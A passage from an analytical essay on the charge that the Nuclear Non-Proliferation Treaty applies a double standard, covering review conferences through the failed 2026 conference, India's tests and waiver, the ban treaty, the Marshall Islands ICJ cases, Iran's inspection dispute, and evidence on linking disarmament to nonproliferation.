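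Non-nuclear-weapon states also probably would never have let the treaty lapse, since they would still have feared more nuclear-armed neighbours. But they could have won concessions in a renewal without threatening to end the treaty. A 25-year extension would have expired in 2020, a year after the United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The nuclear powers would have had to ask for another extension while their record on disarmament was getting worse. They have not needed the other members' agreement for anything comparable since 1995.

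### The thirteen steps and the 2010 plan

The next conference, in 2000, nevertheless produced the most detailed disarmament promises in the treaty's history. The New Agenda Coalition, now made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, led the demand for them. The nuclear powers accepted thirteen "practical steps" to carry out Article VI, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, faster work to bring the test ban into force, and the principle that cuts should be irreversible. UNIDIR counts this as the only review conference to reach consensus without caveats on both an assessment of the past five years and a plan for the next five.

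UNIDIR cites one assessment that the agreement on the thirteen steps hid deep differences behind wording ambiguous enough for every side to claim victory. Observers already thought the steps were unlikely to be carried out. One step called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. By the 2005 conference several nuclear powers had disavowed the thirteen steps, and the conference ended with no agreed document on substance.

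A conference document is a political promise, and a new government can drop it more easily than it can leave a treaty. But the thirteen steps gave critics a specific text to quote, whereas Article VI is vague. Critics were still demanding 26 years later that the nuclear powers reaffirm the "unequivocal undertaking".

In 2010, a month after the United States and Russia signed New START, members regained some of what they had lost. They adopted a 64-point action plan that reaffirmed the thirteen steps as part of a wider bargain, which included commitments on nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. They could not agree on a review of the previous five years, so the conference president issued one as a personal reflection. The Arab states, led by Egypt, also got a promise of a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, which never took place.

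### Two vetoes by nuclear powers

The 2015 review failed partly because of a broken promise to hold a Middle East conference. Arab states wanted a new timetable for the conference, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final document, which contained one. Acheson (2015), in *Uprising*, reports that most closing speakers found the draft unacceptably weak on disarmament. Even so, they were mainly angry that three members had blocked it on behalf of Israel, a state outside the treaty.

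In 1995, the Arab states accepted a permanent treaty partly in return for action on Israel, and they were still seeking that action at the 2015 review conference. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) correctly groups 2015 with the two later failures as a deadlock over a single regional issue, but the issue in 2015 was also part of the 1995 extension deal.

In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document, objecting to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its forces had occupied. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* notes that members had come close to consensus, although they were deeply divided over disarmament, compliance and regional security. At both conferences the vetoes came from nuclear powers rather than from the governments aggrieved about disarmament.

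### How the 2026 draft changed

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 amid low expectations. According to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026), delegations were smaller than usual and only four countries sent a minister to speak at the opening. The New Agenda Coalition (2026) told delegates on 30 April that the nuclear powers had failed to advance disarmament in line with Article VI.

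The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early in May, which gave governments more than two weeks to negotiate. Four revisions followed. Non-nuclear-weapon states made gains at first, but these didn't last. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the 13 May revision added calls for the nuclear powers to act "urgently" or "at an early date", and a reference to the lack of progress on good-faith negotiations.

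The biggest cuts came on 21 May, the day before the conference closed. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that Viet's draft that day had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in the previous draft. The last revision came at midnight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists much of what was cut between the first draft and the last. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, traces the changes in wording.

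| Subject | In an earlier draft | In the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| New START's limits | Call on the United States and Russia to keep to them voluntarily | Nothing |
| The 1995 extension | Does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| First use of nuclear weapons | Call for policies against it | Nothing |
| The undertaking of 2000 to eliminate arsenals | Reaffirmed | "Recalled", and qualified by Article VI |
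| Reducing the risk of war | Agree on measures, such as the lowest feasible alert levels | Explore voluntary measures |
| Humanitarian harm | From "any use" of nuclear weapons | From "nuclear war" |
| Nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct | Interactive session on each of the five at review conferences | Private session, in the next review cycle only |

The deletion about the 1995 extension removed a denial that a permanent treaty meant permanent arsenals. This is the oldest part of the dispute, and non-aligned governments were already worried about it in 1995. Rauf reports that South Africa repeated that denial at the end of the conference, and that Malaysia accused the nuclear powers of trying to normalise their indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

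Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove commitments but also had separate objections. France and Russia said the calls for urgency ignored the strategic context. The United States no longer considered the framework of New START relevant, China resisted wording that favoured the American proposal for talks among all five, and Russia opposed a reference to human control over nuclear weapons. Because a conference president who needs consensus has to satisfy all of these objections, the five could remove much of the substance of the disarmament section without agreeing on much among themselves.

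Non-nuclear-weapon states did win one argument, over the test ban treaty. The American delegation tried to remove the language supporting it, and the great majority of members refused. The final draft still stressed the need for the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and uphold their national moratoriums on testing. The other four nuclear powers had less reason to back Washington on this point. Britain and France have ratified the treaty, and China told the conference that it supported the treaty's purposes. The majority seems to have had more leverage when the nuclear powers were divided.

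The planned sessions on the nuclear powers' reports would have been the most practical gain. The draft of 21 May would have required each of the five to discuss its report in open session, with questions collected beforehand by the UN's disarmament office. By the next morning, the requirement for interactive discussion was gone. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that many non-nuclear-weapon states found it hard not to attribute the late changes to heavy lobbying by the nuclear powers.

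### The paragraph on Iran

By the final day, only paragraph 15 was still in brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed on. Most of it was about compliance with inspections in general, but it ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The United States had made Iran its priority from the first day, when it objected to Iran serving as one of the conference's many vice-presidents. Other governments, including several in Europe, also wanted the document to address Iran's failure to comply with its inspection agreement. The first draft dealt with Iran's safeguards problems and also noted concern about the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. After the United States objected, Viet replaced the passage on the attacks with a general statement that named no country.

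The 13 May revision still supported a diplomatic solution to concerns about Iran's programme, but Iran said even then that it could not accept a text that named its programme as a concern. On 21 May the new sentence replaced the reference to diplomacy. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran, and that Iran rejected it and objected that the text did not condemn the American and Israeli attacks.

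Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made one of the two governments reject it in public. He chose not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral. "No one blocked consensus," he told reporters, because there had been no consensus to block. According to Rauf, China reportedly suggested this approach.

The American delegate then tried to save the paragraphs on strengthening the review process by proposing them as a separate decision. Japan agreed. China replied that members could not pick out one part of a package, and Russia also opposed the proposal. Chatham House counts Iran among the states that blocked it. The non-nuclear-weapon states therefore lost even the weakened reporting sessions, although the United States sided with them this time.

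### Did slow disarmament cause the failure?

Several analysts treat the dispute over Iran as a symptom of a deeper problem. Rauf calls it a proximate cause and holds the nuclear powers' conduct on disarmament responsible for the real damage. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that the imbalance between pressure on countries such as Iran and stalled disarmament erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis. Wan (2026), who directs work on weapons of mass destruction at SIPRI, argues more narrowly in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the focus on Iran obscured how modest the draft already was. Wan also doubts that an agreed document would have addressed the fundamental problems.

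There isn't much evidence that the grievance, though real, kept the document from being adopted. If it had, some government that cared about disarmament should have been preparing to reject the text. Instead, the European Leadership Network observed that a large majority of non-nuclear-weapon states were prepared to adopt a document that largely watered down or neglected their priorities, and that the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition made significant concessions to get one. The United States told the closing session that it had been ready to accept the final draft, and Russia regretted that Viet never put it forward.

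The other threats to consensus were also mostly regional. In the last round Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected, and the deletions upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. Chatham House thinks one of these disputes might have blocked consensus if Iran had not. Faster disarmament would not have settled any of them. Iran did accuse the United States, Britain and France of violating their disarmament obligations, but over paragraph 15 it alleged selective enforcement, complaining that the document singled it out and omitted the attacks on its facilities.

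Elbahtimy suggests a more indirect connection. He noticed that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the final draft because it kept so little of what they wanted. They might have pushed Washington and Tehran harder to compromise if it had offered them more. This is plausible, though it's hard to imagine more pressure from Ireland or Mexico changing either government's mind about Iran.

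The willingness to settle for a weak text probably also reduced the non-nuclear-weapon states' bargaining power. The United States badly wanted the sentence on Iran. In principle, other members could have demanded firm disarmament commitments in return for supporting it, much as South Africa and the Arab states had set terms for the extension in 1995. Mexico complained at the end that there had been no genuine search for a package that balanced everyone's priorities. But Iran's veto would have made such a trade very difficult, since the United States and the New Agenda Coalition could not have secured Iran's consent.

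### Reactions after the conference

The New Agenda Coalition said afterwards that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers, given how much other states had shown. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would continue to meet their nonproliferation obligations while the five neglected disarmament. Wan points out that no state has left the treaty since North Korea in 2003, and Mexico itself cautioned against confusing a failed conference with a failed treaty.

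In October, Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as becoming irrelevant. On 25 November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The next review conference will meet in 2031, 21 years after the last one that agreed on a document.

The American delegation had similarly said on the closing day that the review conference might have lost its relevance, and it blamed Iran. If the United States and the other nuclear powers no longer care whether a conference succeeds, states that want to penalize them for slow disarmament will have to withhold something else.

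## How was the charge used outside the treaty's review meetings?

Governments have also made the double-standard charge while testing bombs, writing a rival treaty, suing the nuclear powers and turning inspectors away. Sometimes a government may have acted because it resented the inequality. At other times it used the charge to justify something it wanted to do anyway, or to organise other governments. The difference matters because a fairer treaty would not have stopped a government that was only looking for an excuse.

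### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the NPT in 1968, complaining that the treaty was discriminatory. In May 1974 it exploded its first nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Because India called the explosion peaceful, it could use the discrimination charge to explain why it had stayed outside the treaty, but not to justify building a bomb.

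India carried out five more tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time openly declared itself a nuclear power. The best-known defence came a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, by Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. Singh asked why India's possession of nuclear weapons would be dangerous if the five powers' possession of them increased security. He wrote that India would accept universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots".

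Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean the divide between states protected by nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, and states without that protection. He described a zone of nuclear protection running from Vancouver to Vladivostok, with Japan, South Korea and Australasia under the American umbrella and China relying on its own arsenal. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. On this account, Japan belongs to the privileged group although it has no nuclear weapons, and disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would remove Japan's privilege along with theirs.

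Singh also argued from history that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option as long as nobody had formally legitimised nuclear weapons, and that the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 formally legitimised them. The test ban treaty followed in 1996, with a clause that made India one of the 44 countries that had to ratify it before it could take effect. Singh called this clause coercive and said it imposed obligations on a state that had refused the treaty. He overstated its effect, since the treaty cannot bind India unless India ratifies it, but the clause did expose India to years of pressure to sign.

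The same essay says that India's "lone touchstone remained national security". China had attacked India in 1962, and India fought Pakistan in 1965. By the 1990s, according to Singh, China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme in flagrant violation of the NPT, and Washington was unable or unwilling to stop it. His complaints about fairness and security are hard to separate here. If the nuclear powers let one of their own break Article I by helping another country build weapons, that country's neighbour has a reason to arm that has little to do with pride.

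Just after the first tests, Vajpayee sent President Bill Clinton a letter that is better evidence of motive than the essay, because he did not write it for publication, though it soon leaked to the New York Times. In it, he justified the tests by pointing to China and Pakistan, and mentioned non-discriminatory disarmament only as something India would support. His party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and its predecessor had wanted an Indian bomb since the 1960s, three decades before the extension that Singh blamed.

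The timing gives Singh some support. In late 1995, a few months after the extension, a government led by the Congress party, the BJP's rival, prepared a test. American satellites spotted the preparations, and Washington talked the government out of it. So the BJP was not alone in feeling pressure to test. But India more likely hurried because a test ban was coming and it feared losing its chance, and a fair ban would have caused the same fear.

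Other observers disagree about the weight of each motive. The South Asian magazine Himal rejected both of Singh's arguments. It said that India was safer in early 1998 than a decade earlier, partly because of better relations with China, and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. In a book published by Brookings, Strobe Talbott, the American official who spent the next two years negotiating with Singh, described the tests as a product of long-festering differences over the rules.

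The treaty's inequality probably mattered most through India's desire for recognition. The NPT made a tested bomb the mark of a special class of states, and India thought it belonged in that class. Singh headed one part of his essay "Join the Club". This was a real effect of an unequal rule, but the grievance is strange, because a government with this motive wants to join the privileged group rather than abolish it.

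His question about why Indian bombs would be more dangerous than American ones also has an answer. *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), by the Harvard scholar Joseph Nye, argued that unequal possession could be morally acceptable because the alternatives, more nuclear states or total disarmament, carried a higher risk of nuclear war. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), in a critical account of Nye's view, explains that he attached conditions. The nuclear powers had to keep the weapons for self-defence only, take special care to avoid using them, respect other states' independence, and reduce their reliance on them. Nye's argument doesn't assume that Indians are less responsible than Americans, but it fails if the nuclear powers ignore the conditions, and Singh could reasonably say in 1998 that they were ignoring the last one.

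Others besides India used the phrase "nuclear apartheid." Three months before the Indian tests, *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, applied it to American sanctions on Pakistan.

### The exemption for India

Ten years after the tests, India got much of what it wanted without joining the treaty. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would work to open civilian nuclear trade with India. This meant undoing rules that India had provoked. Exporting countries had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test to coordinate their controls. In 1992 its members agreed that any country buying reactors or fuel, other than the five nuclear-weapon states, must put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, which India could not do while it was making bombs.

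Under the deal, India split its nuclear programme. It agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to permanent inspection. It kept the other eight and its weapons plants closed. The US Congress changed American law in 2006. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, granted India a waiver on 6 September 2008, and India and the United States signed their agreement the following month.

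NPT members had a strong complaint of selective enforcement. They had given up nuclear weapons partly to get peaceful nuclear trade, and India was getting the trade while keeping its weapons. The waiver also contradicted the principles members had adopted when they extended the treaty permanently in 1995, under which new supply arrangements should require inspections of all the recipient's nuclear material and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

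Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the governments with the best claim to be offended by India's waiver, led the resistance to it in the suppliers' group. They wanted stricter terms, including an end to supply if India tested again. Any of them could have blocked the waiver, but all three gave way under heavy American pressure, after India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing.

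The case for the deal was at least partly principled. India had never signed the NPT and so had not broken it, and it had a better record than Pakistan or China of preventing the spread of its nuclear technology. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the deal because it put more reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Even if the deal was good policy, it showed other governments that a large, friendly country could refuse the treaty, test weapons, wait out the sanctions and end up with most of the benefits of membership.

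Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India, and the United States refused. China then went ahead with two more reactors at Pakistan's Chashma site, saying that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group covered them. It is hard to know whether the Indian waiver caused this, since China had been helping Pakistan for decades, but the waiver certainly made it harder for Washington to object.

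In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, part of the nonproliferation system it had criticised, and China has resisted on the ground that members should belong to the NPT. *Memo from New York* (2026), published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, summarises a commentary in which Sanaa Alvira argues that India benefits from the NPT despite staying outside it, because a weaker treaty would reduce what little multilateral pressure there is on China's nuclear expansion. India still calls for non-discriminatory disarmament, but Alvira thinks much of its standing as a responsible nuclear power has rested on following the treaty's norms voluntarily. That suggests India's apartheid argument depended on its own position, and became less useful to it once other states accepted it as a responsible nuclear power.

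### A ban that applies to everyone

The ban treaty is the clearest case of governments using the charge to organise other governments. It grew out of a sentence in the final document of the 2010 review conference, in which the conference expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on those consequences, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. Delegates heard from doctors, relief agencies and survivors about what a nuclear explosion does and how little anyone could do to help afterwards.

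This approach moved the discussion away from which states may have the weapons, a question on which the nuclear powers could always cite the NPT. It also let other governments act without the nuclear powers' consent. All five nuclear powers stayed away from the first two conferences, though the United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna. Austria issued a pledge there to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually supported it.

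After the 2015 review conference collapsed, the organisers also changed the voting rules by taking the proposal for a ban to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly agreed in December 2016 to hold negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

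Parties to the ban treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the treaty has no cut-off date like the NPT's dividing them into classes. A nuclear-armed state can join either by disarming first or by accepting a "legally binding, time-bound plan" for verified and irreversible elimination (treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In 2022 the parties set a maximum of ten years for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension of up to five. Non-nuclear states had failed since the 1960s to get such a deadline into the NPT, and no state with nuclear weapons has accepted the ban treaty's.

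At the end of November 2026 the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN news report. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states, NATO members, and allies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia as outside the treaty. Parties and signatories together are a narrow majority of the world's countries, but the parties alone are well under half, so writers who describe the ban as the position of nearly all non-nuclear states are exaggerating. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text in 2017 but have not signed it.

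The nuclear powers object that the ban will not remove a single weapon, because it does nothing about the conflicts that make governments want a deterrent. So far it has removed none. They also say that it undermines the NPT by creating a competing standard. Foley, writing for the American website Progressive Hub, answers that states such as New Zealand belong to both treaties and regard them as mutually supportive. Article VI of the NPT also calls for a further treaty, although that treaty would cover general disarmament, not only nuclear weapons.

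The evidence so far favours New Zealand's view. No government has left the NPT to join the ban, and the ban obliges its parties to keep at least the inspection arrangements they already have. A more technical objection is that the ban does not require parties with only basic inspections to accept the stricter IAEA rules known as the Additional Protocol. This is a missed opportunity, but the NPT does not require those rules either.

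The ban's supporters responded to an unequal bargain by promising more restraint. That is some reassurance to nuclear powers that feared the double-standard charge would lead other states to reconsider their own promises. The nuclear powers' difficulties have been diplomatic. They face an organised group that disputes their right to keep the weapons at all, and an ally that wants to sign the ban would have to stop relying on American nuclear protection.

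The parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the parties adopted it by consensus along with nine decisions. They agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off a trust fund to pay for it. They reached agreement more easily than the NPT parties had at their conference in May, partly because the states that would have objected were absent.

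### The Marshall Islands in court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States had conducted 67 nuclear tests, filed cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. It accused the NPT's five nuclear powers of breaching Article VI. Against India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, it argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. The Marshall Islands asked the court to declare a breach and order the accused states to take all necessary steps to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

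Six of the nine cases never began, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a law firm's summary, notes that only Britain, India and Pakistan had made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. The other six states would have had to agree to these particular cases, and none did. They included the United States, which had carried out the tests on Marshallese territory. A separate suit against the United States in American courts also failed.

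On 5 October 2016 the ICJ dismissed the remaining three cases. Its press release on the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), gives the reason as the absence of a dispute between the two countries. The majority reasoned that a dispute must exist before a state files its case, so arguing in court was not enough. The accused state must also have known, or been in a position to know, that the other side positively opposed its views.

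The Marshall Islands pointed to what it had said at international meetings. At the Nayarit conference, two months before it sued Britain, it had declared that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The judges found this too general because it did not specify what Britain had done wrong. They also noted that Britain had not attended the conference.

The International Court of Justice split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. One dissenting judge argued that a dispute can take shape during the proceedings and that there was evidence of one forming beforehand. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, complained more bluntly that the court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The dissenters had the stronger practical argument, since the Marshall Islands could in theory have sent Britain a letter, waited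 for a reply and filed the same case again. A determined applicant could meet the majority's test with little effort, but not by making the double-standard charge in the usual way, which is to address all the nuclear powers at once from a conference podium.

In February 2017 Britain closed that route by changing its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four NPT nuclear powers had also consented to the court's jurisdiction. The grievance behind the suit was sincere, and the suit's whole aim was disarmament. But the Marshall Islands was not withholding any cooperation from the nuclear powers, so it had nothing to bargain with once the judges had turned it away.

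### Iran, Israel and the inspectors

Iranian officials present the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as an attack on an NPT member by a nuclear-armed non-member and its protector. Israel and the United States bombed several of those sites in June 2025 and attacked nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran is a party to the treaty and has no known nuclear weapon, and its nuclear sites are subject to inspection. Israel has never joined the treaty and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though almost every other government assumes it has them. IAEA inspectors may not visit its main nuclear complex, at Dimona.

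Their complaint has a precedent. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, which was also a party to the treaty. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Israel has not done so, and the Council has never enforced the request.

Arab governments have tried for years to use this contrast to rally other governments. In 2009 they narrowly won a resolution on Israel's nuclear capabilities at the IAEA's annual conference, but they later lost votes on similar texts. Iran also tried in September 2025. With Russia, China and a few others, it proposed that the conference prohibit attacks on inspected nuclear sites, but it withdrew the draft before a vote.

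Western governments reply that Iran's breaches are a separate matter. Iran accepted inspections by treaty and Israel did not, so only Iran can violate that obligation. Iran's failure to declare nuclear material also came two decades before Israel attacked it, so the attack cannot explain the failure. According to a report carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, the IAEA found in May 2025 that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some activities had used undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day.

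This reply is sound as far as inspections go. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says that such obligations "are not optional" and lists the times the board gave Iran more time, but it does not mention the bombing. The IAEA's rules provide for the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, not for individual members to destroy the facilities. A government can think that Iran broke its agreement and also that the attacks were a double standard.

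The reply also has the awkward implication that a state that wants a bomb does better to stay out of the treaty, as Israel did, than to join it and cheat. India's exemption supports the same conclusion. *The Nonproliferation Complex* goes further and argues that nonproliferation has become a permanent justification for war, with Iraq in 2003 as its main example. That reads too much into one case, but the attacks on Iran are now a second.

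Iran has withheld cooperation. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to weapons grade, and the agency no longer knows where the material is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the three months before the November board meeting. In September, Iran called routine inspections under continuous aggression "materially impracticable", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). The four Western governments answer that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran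 to grant access*, 2026).

Unfairness is probably not the main reason for Iran's refusal. A government that expects more air strikes has an interest in hiding what survived the last ones. Iran is also bargaining. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a Saudi-owned newspaper, reports that Grossi said in November that Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. Iran would have enough reason to refuse without the comparison with Israel, though the comparison makes the refusal easier to defend at home and abroad.

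The comparison has not won Iran much support on the IAEA board either. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that only Russia, China and Niger voted against. The non-compliance resolution of June 2025 had passed with 19 votes, so backing for action against Iran was higher after two rounds of bombing than before them. The board's membership changes every year, so the two votes are only loosely comparable. Russia and China can still veto any sanctions, and they have their own reasons to protect Iran.

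As of late November 2026, Iran remained a party to the NPT. Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) connects growing calls to reconsider membership with the attacks and continued threats, not with slow disarmament. Writing in the Russian magazine Profil on 23 November, Tserkovny (2026) quoted lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi as saying that withdrawal bills were registered and members had the will to pass them.

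If Iran left the treaty, it could cite the air strikes as the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires, and they would be a more convincing reason than most. But Iranian politicians have threatened to leave for years, and the threat gives Iran leverage only while it remains a member.

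## Has the double-standard charge changed what states do?

American governments have sometimes acted as though the double-standard charge has changed what states do. The linkage hypothesis is the claim that progress on disarmament by nuclear-weapon states increases other states' support for nonproliferation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, a bipartisan congressional commission warned in 2009 that some nations might show less restraint, or do less for nonproliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps to rely less on their weapons. A year later the Obama administration said in its nuclear policy review that taking Article VI seriously would make it easier to win broad support for stronger rules.

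What the nuclear powers do with their arsenals could contribute to proliferation directly, by leading another government to seek a bomb. It could also contribute indirectly, if a government that doesn't want a bomb declines to help enforce or tighten the rules, which makes it easier for some other country to get one. Supporters of disarmament mostly rely on the indirect link. One of them, David Shorr, is quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation as saying he knew nobody who expected arms cuts to change minds in Tehran or Pyongyang. He expected cuts to take attention away from American policy and to win support for pressure on Iran and North Korea.

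### Who builds a bomb, and why

The evidence that slow disarmament directly leads states to seek nuclear weapons is weak. Scheinman finds that security best explains the known cases of proliferation. Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars with their neighbours, India wanted to counter China, and North Korea presumably fears attack. Prestige and regime survival also matter, but Scheinman sees no case in which slow disarmament explains a state's decision to seek the weapons.

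The timing doesn't give the linkage hypothesis much support either. Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts. South Africa dismantled its bombs in the same period, and Brazil and Argentina gave up their presumed weapons programmes, but domestic politics may explain these decisions. Brazil and Argentina had just moved from military to civilian rule. South Africa's outgoing government did not want its successors to inherit the arsenal, as the researcher Kori Schake told a House Armed Services Committee hearing in August 2012 (*Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013). Scheinman calls the history largely inconclusive, partly because so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

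The risk that American disarmament would lead allies to build their own bombs also counts against the hypothesis. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told the same hearing that the traditional danger of proliferation came from rich, advanced countries, not from poor ones such as North Korea. A State Department advisory board, cited by the Arms Control Association, called American nuclear protection the most important reason many allies had renounced nuclear weapons. That is plausible for countries such as Japan and West Germany, but the board's claim is about whether the United States will defend its allies, which it could still do with a smaller arsenal.

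### Five routes from disarmament to cooperation

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, tried to set out every argument on both sides in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012). He grouped them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and summarised the results in a 2013 Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*.

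The usual security objection to linkage is that governments worry about regional rivals, not the five nuclear-weapon states. Knopf answers that the rival is sometimes one of the five, as China is for India. In that case the rival's arsenal matters a great deal, though cuts to Britain's would not.

The institutional argument is that the NPT is an exchange, so if the nuclear powers look unlikely to deliver their side, other members may stop delivering theirs to avoid being cheated. The argument from norms is that powerful countries show others what a modern state is supposed to have, which may be why some poor countries run national airlines that they do not need and can barely afford. On this view, a great power that relies on nuclear weapons makes other states more likely to want them.

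Foreign behaviour can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave an example in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. In October 2009 Russian officials publicly discussed a new doctrine that would allow preventive nuclear strikes. The version Russia adopted in February 2010 did not mention such strikes, and it narrowed the conditions for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. Sagan credits American consultations with helping the moderates in Moscow, though Russian officials could have had other reasons for dropping the idea.

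Knopf thinks that fairness, which involves both norms and psychology, is the strongest reason to expect a link. Non-nuclear-weapon states complain that the nuclear powers ask them for new commitments without having kept their own earlier ones. People who feel unfairly treated often react emotionally, so a government might refuse to help even though more nuclear states would leave it worse off. Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that much of the developing world sees the treaty's problems as overwhelmingly problems of justice. Knopf and two colleagues later studied the psychology further. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Behavioral Economics and Nuclear Weapons*, they found that fairness concerns recur in nuclear decisions, but that behavioural economics cannot yet replace older ways of explaining those decisions.

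Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase support for nonproliferation, though probably only modestly. He reasons that each argument for a link between the two limits the matching argument against it. There may be no link for some countries, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them, so some link probably exists and varies in strength.

This shows less than it seems to. Few people would deny that disarmament could sometimes matter to some government, and a list of ways it could matter doesn't show how many governments it affects. The psychology is also easier to believe of a person than of a foreign ministry, which has lawyers, a budget and several months for emotions to subside.

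### Counting warheads

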